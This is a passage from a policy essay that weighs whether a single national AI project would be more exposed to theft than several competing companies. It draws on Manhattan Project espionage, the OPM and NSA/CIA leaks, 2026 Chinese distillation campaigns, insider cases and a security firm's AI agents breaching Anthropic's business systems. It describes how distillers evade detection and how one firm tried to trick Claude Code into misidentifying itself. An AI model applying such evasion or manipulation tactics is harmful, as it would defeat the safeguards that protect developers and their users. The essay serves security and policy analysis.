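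Los Alamos had the tightest security. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes a fence nine and a half feet high around the technical area, with alarms and 159 floodlights, and a second fence that also enclosed the town. Censors read everyone's private mail. Inside the fence, though, the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted his scientists to talk freely. Anyone whose work would benefit from a document could see it, and scientists discussed the work at a weekly colloquium. Groves complained, and they compromised by keeping technicians out of the colloquium. Night patrols confiscated about thirty documents a week that had been left unlocked.

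The Manhattan Project vetted people strictly, except when doing so would have excluded someone it needed. In June 1943 a counterintelligence officer concluded that Oppenheimer might still have links to the Communist Party. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month because he considered him essential, and later wrote that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

### The spies at Los Alamos

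Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came through Britain's vetting system. He joined British atomic research in 1941 despite concerns at the security service MI5 (Kassimeris and Price, 2023, *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’*). Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who recruited him, vouched for him. Later that year, Fuchs offered his services to Soviet intelligence. According to BBC News, an MI5 officer thought him "rather safer in America", where he would find it hard to meet communists, and the British decided not to tell the Americans too much about his past. Groves accepted a British assurance that everyone in their mission had clearance, and Fuchs reached Los Alamos as one of the mission's nineteen members.

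Two other spies identified in the 1950s had no foreign sponsor. The table draws on the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*. Implosion uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core until it detonates.

| Spy | Access | What he passed on | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the Theoretical Division, from the British mission | Detailed designs of the weapons | Confessed in January 1950, largely because American codebreakers had read Soviet messages |
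| Theodore Hall | Physicist, and at 19 the youngest scientist there | Data on implosion, which confirmed and added to Fuchs's | The FBI questioned him but did not want to reveal the codebreaking in court |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist posted to work on implosion | Information about the bomb, through his wife and his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg | Confessed in 1950 after Fuchs's courier led the FBI to him |

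None of the three knew that the others were spying. Other spies remain unidentified, including an American source codenamed QUANTUM, who sold or gave away details of a method for enriching uranium. In the summer of 1944 a stranger left a package of secret documents at the Soviet consulate in New York, and Soviet intelligence never found out who it was.

Manhattan Project security officers discovered Soviet approaches to physicists at Berkeley in February 1943 and moved some of the scientists away from secret work by having them drafted. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes the project's official history, which lists more than 1,500 leaks, about 100 suspected cases of espionage and about 200 of sabotage. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. The New York Times' *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* (2014)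 described the espionage cases as confirmed, although the official history calls them only suspected. The article also faulted the government for not realising that its Soviet ally was trying to steal the bomb. The Berkeley investigation, however, suggests that officers knew to look for Soviet spies but missed the best ones.

### What the Soviet Union gained

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using a design almost identical to the one the Americans had tested four years earlier. According to the Department of Energy, espionage probably saved the Soviets at least 12 to 18 months. In 1994, the Federation of American Scientists cited estimates of about two years. Without spies, the Soviet test might have come in late 1950 or 1951.

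It is not clear that concentration attracted the spies. Soviet intelligence first heard of a possible bomb in September 1941, probably from an agent in the British government, almost a year before the US Army set up the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, warned Stalin after noticing that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. The weapon's importance was enough to make it a target, and the secrecy helped reveal that importance. This fits the Harrises' view that a merger adds little temptation once a rival understands what is at stake. It also fits Bier's observation that an attacker may learn what is valuable from what the defender protects.

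Concentration may also have encouraged leaks because some spies wanted to prevent an American monopoly. Most of the spies volunteered out of conviction, not for money, and FAS suggests that some may have wanted to create a balance of terror quickly, before the West could exploit its advantage. Employees of a single AI project might leak secrets for the same reason if they believed that the project would let one country dominate the rest. Investigators who looked for debts and foreign contacts could easily miss such people.

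The openness inside Los Alamos probably let the Soviet Union steal more secrets, since a theoretical physicist at the laboratory could learn a great deal about the whole weapon. Groves limited the damage by forbidding staff there to discuss engineering details of other sites. But the Soviet Union also had sources elsewhere, so this restriction only slowed its spying.

### The personnel office

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held the background investigations of people who had applied for security clearances. Hackers, whom SecurityWeek describes as probably based in China, obtained information on roughly 21.5 million people who had undergone such checks, along with 5.6 million fingerprints. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reports that they first took manuals, then copied the background files in July and August 2014. In December they used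 a connected data centre at the Interior Department to get 4.2 million personnel records. They took the fingerprints in March 2015, less than a month before OPM noticed the hackers.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) held very valuable files and guarded them badly. A former senior NSA official called the files "crown-jewels material" (The Intercept, 2016), yet OPM spent $2 million on cybersecurity in 2015, a small fraction of what other agencies spent and about nine cents for each person whose background file was stolen. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) blamed the agency's leaders and culture, not its technology.

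The OPM breach is the clearest example of concentration making a loss larger. One campaign of break-ins exposed people throughout the government, and the hackers were probably attracted in part by how complete the collection was. If each department had kept its own files, they would have needed many successful attacks to get as much. But keeping records in a second place, the Interior Department's data centre, did little good because its network was connected to OPM's. The case is also weak evidence against a well-funded AI project, since nobody proposes to protect one as cheaply as OPM protected its files.

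### The hacking tools

The NSA and the CIA, which would help defend a national AI project, both lost hacking tools at around the same time. These losses are harder for supporters of state protection to explain.

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began to publish tools the NSA had used to spy on other countries. The group seemed to have inside knowledge of the agency. When Jake Williams, a security consultant, wrote about the group, it correctly identified him as a former member of the NSA's hacking unit, a job he had never made public, according to the Star-Advertiser's *Security breach, spilled secrets have shaken NSA to its core*. After fifteen months, investigators still didn't know whether hackers, an insider or both were responsible, The Daily Wire noted, quoting *The New York Times*.

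The WannaCry attack of 2017 used one of the tools stolen from the NSA. The CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a case note from a NATO-accredited research centre, describes how somebody modified another tool to attack newer Cisco equipment than the original could. The NSA still had its own copies, but it could no longer control who used the tools or how others changed them.

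The CIA's loss is better documented, because the agency investigated itself. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that an employee stole between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of material in spring 2016. The agency noticed only in March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the files. The unit that built the tools had let its staff share administrators' passwords, had no effective controls on removable drives, and had not divided most of its sensitive cyber weapons into compartments. Its network nevertheless met all the agency's security requirements, so compliance with written standards may not be enough to prevent theft from AI projects, whether there is one or several.

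The thief already worked there, so the concentration of secrets did not draw him in from outside, but it did determine how much he could take. The task force thought that WikiLeaks probably did not have the "Gold" folder, which held the finished versions of the tools, partly because it was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to copy. This gives some support to RAND's hope that the size of model weights will help defenders. But if the upper estimate of 34 terabytes is right, one employee on an unmonitored network removed far more data than many AI models contain.

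The two agencies also provide a rough test of dispersal. Each had its own arsenal, and nothing public suggests that either theft exposed the other agency's tools. The United States therefore had two arsenals to protect and lost tools from both, but neither thief got everything. Splitting a prize into different parts should limit each theft in this way, but holding near-copies of the same AI model would not.

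### Secrets that stayed secret

The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Germany and Japan. Germany had its own atomic programme and tried to build a large spy network in the United States. American authorities quickly caught most of the agents, and none got into the project. German physicists heard rumours and suspected that somebody was building a bomb, but learned nothing more.

The Manhattan Project used the same fences, censors and clearances against Germany and the Soviet Union, but only the Soviet Union got past them. It devoted enormous resources to spying on its allies, and it had sympathisers among the people the project needed to hire. Security that stops one hostile state can evidently fail against another, so Germany's failure is weak evidence of how an AI project would fare against a rival with many willing helpers.

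Sharing secrets with partners also led to leaks. Britain and Canada ran their own parts of the atomic programme and did their own vetting, and Fuchs came from the British part. The physicists Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo both spied for the Soviet Union while at a Canadian laboratory. May visited the American project's Chicago laboratory several times in 1944 and met Groves, then passed on what he had learned. Supporters of a single AI project worry about this weakest-link problem, which would also affect an international consortium that accepted each member's clearances without checking them. But a purely American atomic project would still have employed the spies Hall and Greenglass, who were both American.

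WannaCry shows the danger of a shared supplier. Its victims had no common management or store of secrets, but they all used Windows. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed the American government for stockpiling software flaws that it often couldn't protect. Opponents of a single AI project can cite the leak of a single well-guarded collection, while supporters can point out that dispersal didn't protect the people attacked with it.

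### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Gibbons criticises nuclear analogies for AI in her September 2026 article, but she accepts the comparison as a warning against leaving enormous decisions to single individuals. She notes that some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch. Much of the harm from AI, however, would come after a company releases a general-purpose model to the public and people misuse it. Nuclear weapons do their harm directly, and nuclear programmes have no comparable public release.

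The Manhattan Project had no customers, so it could try to hide the bomb from everyone outside the project. A company that sells a frontier model has to let strangers use it, which exposes the model to distillation, where outsiders train their own model on its outputs. A state AI project that served only the government could restrict access more as the Manhattan Project did.

The economic historian Adam Tooze objects on economic grounds to comparing the AI race with the Manhattan Project. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) emphasises that private wealth and debt finance today's AI race, and he cites a colleague's remark that cancelling the Manhattan Project wouldn't have caused a stock market crash. If even Groves, who had no investors to repay, put speed ahead of vetting, a company that owes its investors a quick return may find it even harder to slow down for security. A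 government that took over the companies might relieve that pressure, or might take it on along with their debts.

For theft, the most important difference is how much of the finished product a thief can carry away. At its peak, the Manhattan Project employed fewer than 2 per cent of its workers at Los Alamos. Most of the others built or ran the plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, and a bomb design is useless without one of these materials. Fuchs could pass on the design but not the plants, and Wellerstein has seen estimates that the Soviet bomb took about 600,000 people, slightly more than the American one.

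Stolen model weights differ from a stolen bomb design because the file is already the finished product. Algorithmic secrets are more like the bomb design, since a rival still has to build something with them. The one or two years that espionage saved the Soviet Union are therefore a better guide to how much time stolen algorithmic secrets might save a rival than to how much stolen weights might. Even for algorithmic secrets the comparison is rough, because AI research moves faster than the construction of a plutonium plant.

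### Why the record is hard to read

These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often concentrated secrets leak. If thieves stole from four of the American government's comparable collections over the period, the failure rate would be 10 per cent if there were forty such collections and 80 per cent if there were five. Nobody outside government can count these collections, and agencies have good reason not to publicise secrets they are still keeping.

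Successful thefts can also stay hidden. Historians confirmed a fourth spy at Los Alamos, Oscar Seborer, only in September 2019, more than seventy years after he worked there, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The fourth atomic spy* (2021). The CIA's investigators admitted that they might never have noticed the theft of the agency's files if the thief had given them to a foreign state instead of WikiLeaks. The public record therefore misses both successes and failures, and there is no way to tell which it misses more of.

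Much of the evidence that security was good comes from the people responsible for it. After the war the Army advertised the bomb as its best-kept secret. Wellerstein treats this story as one of several competing accounts of the project. Officials later released a page of the official history that praised the "skill and ingenuity" of the agents who investigated espionage. FAS calls the page flattering.

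None of the four cases lets us compare one project with several rivals holding nearly the same secret, which is the choice in AI. The Manhattan Project had partners but no American competitor, and the NSA and CIA had different tools. The cases refute the claims that state protection always works and that a concentrated secret always gets out, but they can't show whether three AI companies would lose their models sooner than one merged project.

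These cases are more useful for showing why security fails. Groves overruled his security officers to finish the bomb sooner, and the CIA's toolmakers neglected their own security as they rushed to meet the agency's needs. In both cases, the people in charge knew the risks and accepted them for the sake of the mission. A government that merged its AI companies to beat China would give the new project's leaders the same reason to make exceptions to security rules.

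## Attempts to take frontier models from today's competing companies

The leading American AI companies have nearly equal models, so their recent experience is a closer parallel to the choice between one project and several than the history of the atomic bomb is. Chinese companies have reportedly copied abilities from four American developers' models by asking the models questions. Employees and a security start-up have also taken, or allegedly tried to take, confidential material from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

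### The September 2026 advisory

The main accusation comes from *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning to American industry from the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity. The agencies name six Chinese companies that they say have been distilling American models since at least late 2024, collecting billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation, but they don't say that it ordered it.

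| Company | Period | American models | Purpose or detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Training R1 and V3; reasoning, legal work, writing |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok | Training Kimi K2 and K3; software engineering, mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT | Improving its models' programming and customer service |
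| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini | Improving M2; reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT | Improving Step 4; programming, work as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT | Billions of tokens, including output from GPT-5.5 |

The distiller collects answers from the American company's model to train on, without taking any of the company's files. It particularly wants the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that leads up to an answer, because a model can learn far more from it than from the answer alone.

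Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so the distillers have to reach them indirectly. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests to an American model and hide who sent them. Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among developers, and use software that switches to another route when one is blocked. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

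Anthropic has published more exact figures, which SCSP, a Washington research group, collected in its October 2026 report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Anthropic attributes at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to operators affiliated with Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. SCSP notes that these are one company's allegations, which nobody has independently verified, and that the figures cover different periods.

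The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June 2026 through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. It averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but each account made only about 26, no more than a busy programmer might make, so checking accounts one at a time would reveal very little. The speed at which such campaigns can switch targets is also a problem. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

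The agencies also say that the Chinese companies try to distil the "best capabilities and proprietary features of each U.S. frontier model." All six used Claude, five used GPT, and none relied on a single American developer. They seem to have chosen models for their capabilities rather than because they were poorly guarded.

### China's response

The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, who heads its science and technology office, told federal agencies that mostly China-based groups were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). China rejected the more detailed September accusation within a day. A foreign ministry spokesperson credited China's progress to its own technological strength and told the United States to stop making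 "unfounded accusations or smears." DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports a fuller answer from the commerce ministry, which called distillation a neutral technique that AI companies everywhere use to learn from one another. The ministry said some American companies had themselves disclosed distilling many Chinese models. It accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

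The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. The three American agencies call it legitimate and useful, and SCSP calls it standard. They object to distilling without permission, and to the false accounts and hidden identities used to do so. The charge of double standards is weaker, because anyone can download the Chinese models, whereas the American companies' terms forbid what the distillers did. Still, violating a supplier's terms of use is much less serious than breaking into its data centre, and calling both theft hides the difference.

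### How much of China's progress came from distillation

The agencies say that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. If so, the evidence of independent Chinese progress is weaker than it looked in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1. The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data by distillation.

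The agencies' evidence about DeepSeek doesn't fit this claim very well. They list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least three of them, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025, and most of the others came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3. But the list omits o1, the obvious model to copy when building R1. DeepSeek also accounts for only about a third of one per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, though it may have relied more on other companies' models.

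The agencies make a more specific accusation against Moonshot, saying that it extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score.

SCSP also uses the index to track the gap between the best American model and the best Chinese one. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025, although more Chinese companies were distilling by then. SCSP accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that nobody can separate those from the effects of copying using benchmark scores. Distillation probably helped all six companies, some of them a great deal, but nobody outside them can say how far behind they would be without it.

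### The Google engineer

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the data centres that train its AI models. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them to his personal Google account. According to The Wire China, he started in May 2022, the month he first spoke to the chairman of a Beijing start-up that soon offered him a job as chief technology officer. He later founded his own company in China. In his slides at an investors' event in Beijing, he promised to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform he had worked on at Google.

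Google took about a year and a half to notice Ding's uploads. In December 2023 its security staff found that he had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video call. Ding, who was in China, denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Google discovered that he had uploaded more than 14,000 pages only after it received a tip three weeks later about his activities in Beijing.

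The trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its networking cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. They would help someone build a machine for training large models, but they did not include any model weights. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone else.

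In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria let the trade secret counts stand but called the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

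Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and asked for three months of home confinement (MLex, *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case*, 2026). Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing, but in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities connected with MiraclePlus, the Chinese investment firm that had backed it (China Money Network, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026).

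The Ding case is evidence of how little skill a thief needed. Ding was a mid-level engineer who used an ordinary laptop and an account in his own name, and he advertised his knowledge on stage. A trained agent would have been more careful. After the August ruling, the case is not proof that China has spies in every AI company.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations. Security cameras had recorded him about half a dozen times in September near the room, which he was not authorized to use. A camera that OpenAI installed afterwards showed him checking behind the television. These details come from the criminal complaint, as reported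 in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. He pleaded not guilty, according to a November 2026 report by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*. The recorder had probably been there for about two days, and its contents were encrypted. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. That is reassuring about the files, but the recorder was meant to capture conversations, and the experts at RAND's workshop feared that some algorithmic secrets could leak that way.

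OpenAI caught this much faster than Google caught Ding, and it used its own AI models to identify the recorder and find out where it had come from. But the room had no camera when somebody planted the recorder, and the engineer had worked at the company for more than a year.

### The intrusion into Anthropic

In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software. The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Washington Post*. Cathedral has its roots in DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, and sells AI security tools to government and business.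 It was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find flaws.

Cathedral's agents reached meeting notes, salaries, job offer details, and staff messages about advanced AI models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems and reached some customers' contact details. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems, or the model weights.

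The two companies disagree about how much this matters. Cathedral described it as a wake-up call, because a weakness in ordinary office software was enough to endanger one of the most advanced organisations in the country. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security, broken some of the programme's rules and failed to disclose everything it did. Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

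Both have something to sell, so a third view is useful. Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, read the draft report at the *Post*'s invitation. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem, that every company struggles with outside software connected to its systems, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

Anthropic's statement also leaves open how valuable the staff messages were, and that has not been made public. Messages about advanced models can contain algorithmic secrets, so an intruder could learn something valuable without accessing code or weights.

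### Model weights

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of frontier model weights. The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA differed from such a theft because Meta was already giving copies to approved researchers and the model was not the best at the time.

The distillation campaigns are some evidence that the six Chinese companies do not have the weights of the latest American models. A company that had a copy of Claude could run it on its own chips and query it freely, without thousands of fake accounts. This inference is far from certain, because an intelligence service might steal a model and keep it from its own country's companies, and stolen weights go out of date when the victim releases something better.

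The companies' defences don't deserve the credit for this either. Recent reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 on RAND's scale, well short of what should stop a leading state. A competent thief might also go unnoticed. And stealing the weights may not seem worth the trouble as long as anybody with a false name can buy a model's answers for a few dollars.

### What this means for one project

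Distillers targeted all four American developers at once, so this record gives no sign that having several companies leads attackers to leave some of them alone. This fits the Harrises' claim that China already targets every leading laboratory, and it supports the view that competing companies simply give attackers more to attack. However, distillation takes few resources, so a distiller never has to choose between targets. Stealing weights takes scarce specialists, and an intelligence service might still have to decide where to send them.

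The companies also missed things that a single developer might have seen. The agencies say that distillers spread their requests over several providers so that none of them sees the whole campaign, and they advise the companies, cloud providers and resellers to share information. A merged project would have all its own records in one place. But distillers now have to collect the best features of each model separately, and a merged project might combine those features in one model.

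The insider cases are stronger evidence for better security than for a merger. Google could have stopped Ding's uploads with tighter controls on work laptops, and OpenAI could have put a camera in its executive conference room sooner. Government vetting might have turned up Ding's second job, but several companies could use the same vetting. A merger would also have given someone in his position more to copy. Cathedral's route into Anthropic would exist in any project that connected outside software to its internal systems, regardless of how many rivals the project had.

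One clear advantage of a closed project is that it could stop selling access. Outsiders could then distil its model only by recruiting an authorised user. Companies that depend on selling access can only make distillation harder. The agencies suggest that these companies watch for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, but an honest customer who looked suspicious would then get worse answers without knowing why.

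A government could close the channel without a merger by forbidding several companies to sell their best models. Either way, the public could no longer use those models, and outsiders could no longer test them. Foreign competitors might gain. The Associated Press notes that Kimi K3 and other Chinese models are already winning customers in the United States because they are cheap and efficient. If those models depend on distillation as heavily as the American agencies believe, they would start to fall behind once their developers could no longer collect answers from the American models. If they don't, their developers would take over the market once the American models were withdrawn.

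## What a successful theft would change

Nobody has confirmed a theft of frontier weights, so analysts have to reason about what the effects would be. These would depend largely on how far ahead the victim was and who else had a comparable model.

### The same theft in two worlds

Suppose a foreign state steals the best American model. In one case, a single project is 18 months ahead of everybody else. In the other, three companies are level with each other and nine months ahead of the thief. The figures are invented, but nine months is realistic. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall that far behind (*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

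| | One project, 18 months ahead | Three level companies, 9 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief gains | 18 months | 9 months |
| Holders of the capability afterwards | Two | Four |
| Who can defend with a comparable model | The project, and anyone it agrees to help | The three companies and all their customers |

If the thief used the model to look for flaws in software, customers of the three companies could already be looking for the same flaws with similar models. If there were only one project, hospitals, banks and allied governments would have to ask it for help, and the project might take weeks to decide whom to help.

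This comparison changes both the number of developers and the length of their lead. A merger might lengthen the lead by pooling chips, or by ending sales of models that outsiders learn from. But if the lead stayed at nine months, a thief would gain the same nine months whether there was one project or three. The number of developers also doesn't determine how well everyone else can defend themselves, because a single project that sold its best model widely would leave outsiders better equipped than three companies that kept theirs to themselves.

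Forethought points out that a country should discount its lead by the chance that somebody steals the model. In the earlier hypothetical contest, a thief had a 50 per cent chance against a single project and a 75 per cent chance against one of several near-copies. If a theft wipes out the whole lead, the single project's 18-month lead shrinks by an average of 9 months, to 9, and the three companies' 9-month lead shrinks by an average of 6.75 months, to 2.25. Critics of a merger can say that theft takes away more months when there is one project, and supporters can reply that the country still keeps a longer lead. The months that remain should matter more to someone who wants time for safety research, while the size of the thief's jump should matter more to someone who fears a sudden shift in the balance of power.

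### Whether ending a monopoly is a gain

Theft from a sole leader also ends its monopoly. Some of the Los Alamos spies seem to have wanted to end the American monopoly on the atomic bomb. Anyone who opposes a single AI project because it concentrates power has some reason to welcome a second holder.

A successful theft would do some good in foreign affairs, since a country with its own copy of the model is harder to bully, but it would do much less good at home. If a president captured the project and turned it against American citizens, a copy in a Chinese data centre would not help an American court examine the project's models, or give the opposition an AI of its own. The theft might even help the president, who could cite it as a reason for secrecy and emergency powers.

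Theft also gives the model to a group with good spies, whether or not that group should have it. Because theft shortens the project's lead, it leaves less time to check that the next model is safe. A better way to break the monopoly is to make the project license its model to allies, courts or competing companies, because somebody can then choose the recipients and attach conditions. Theft is preferable only if the project has already escaped every lawful control, and even then much depends on who steals the model.

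A successful theft might not end the monopoly in practice. A country with the weights but few chips can run the model and still be unable to compete with its owner.

### What a thief can do with few chips

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment at Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia to work out how much power the buildings could use, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that about 113,000 chips were in operation, with the combined performance of 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity, roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

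The number of copies of a model that can run at once is roughly proportional to the number of chips, so a thief with a tenth of the victim's chips can run about a tenth as many copies. Suppose, for simplicity, that each H100-equivalent can run one copy at a useful speed. Colossus 2 could then run 1.1 million copies and Horinger 81,000, about a fourteenth as many. A larger model would lower both numbers but leave the ratio unchanged.

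That is a severe handicap in a research race, where the copies do the work of scientists and also need chips for their experiments. The thief probably wouldn't be 14 times slower, because each additional researcher adds less than the one before, but it would fall behind again after catching up.

It matters much less for a single cyberattack. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes a nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government in July that used at most eight AI agents over four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. At one copy per H100-equivalent, Horinger could run about 10,000 such operations simultaneously, which is probably more than there are worthwhile targets.

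Comparing two sites is only a rough guide to what two countries could do. Cottier and Bye think only two other Chinese data centres are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, but a government could combine many smaller ones. Measuring capacity in H100s is also imperfect, because running AI agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as calculation speed. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The true ratio of copies could therefore be higher or lower than 14.

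China's shortage of AI computing power will probably last several years. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. A change in American export policy could ease the shortage faster than Huawei can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Export controls on chips therefore also limit what a thief can do with stolen weights.

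### How stolen models age

Stolen weights also lose value with time. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked five benchmarks and found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The annual fall in price is 75-fold when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold two years later.

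A thief who has the weights but not the methods behind them is left with an ageing model, which only the thief's own engineers can make cheaper to run. After a year, the victim's newest model might do the same work for a thirteenth of the cost. If the victim also had 14 times as many chips as the thief, it could do about 180 times as much work of the same quality.

This is probably too high. Roodman and Bye measured prices, not costs, and they suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new capability until competition brings the price down. One of their readers pointed out that investors may also be subsidising the low prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the yearly decline, ranging from 3.2-fold on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold. With the lowest of these, the victim's advantage after a year would still be about 45-fold.

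In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, the economist Tabarrok (2026) concludes that openly downloadable models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. For the same reason, stolen models are less of a threat in a commercial or military race than they appear. Falling prices are much less reassuring about misuse, because a model that can help somebody make a biological weapon will still be able to do so when its successors cost a thirteenth as much.

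Algorithmic secrets can stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because they improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Some lose their value within weeks, though, so a thief would ideally have a source who keeps sending new ones. The source would not have to send much. In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) compares leaking one kilobyte of important insights a month, a paragraph or two of text, with moving two terabytes of weights. He calls this a millionfold difference, but by his own figures it is two billionfold. He also thinks around 1,000 employees of a leading company have broad access to its methods and could probably reproduce them from memory.

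Stolen weights might keep their value for longer if the model could do AI research, because the thief could use it to find new methods and would have less need to steal them.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

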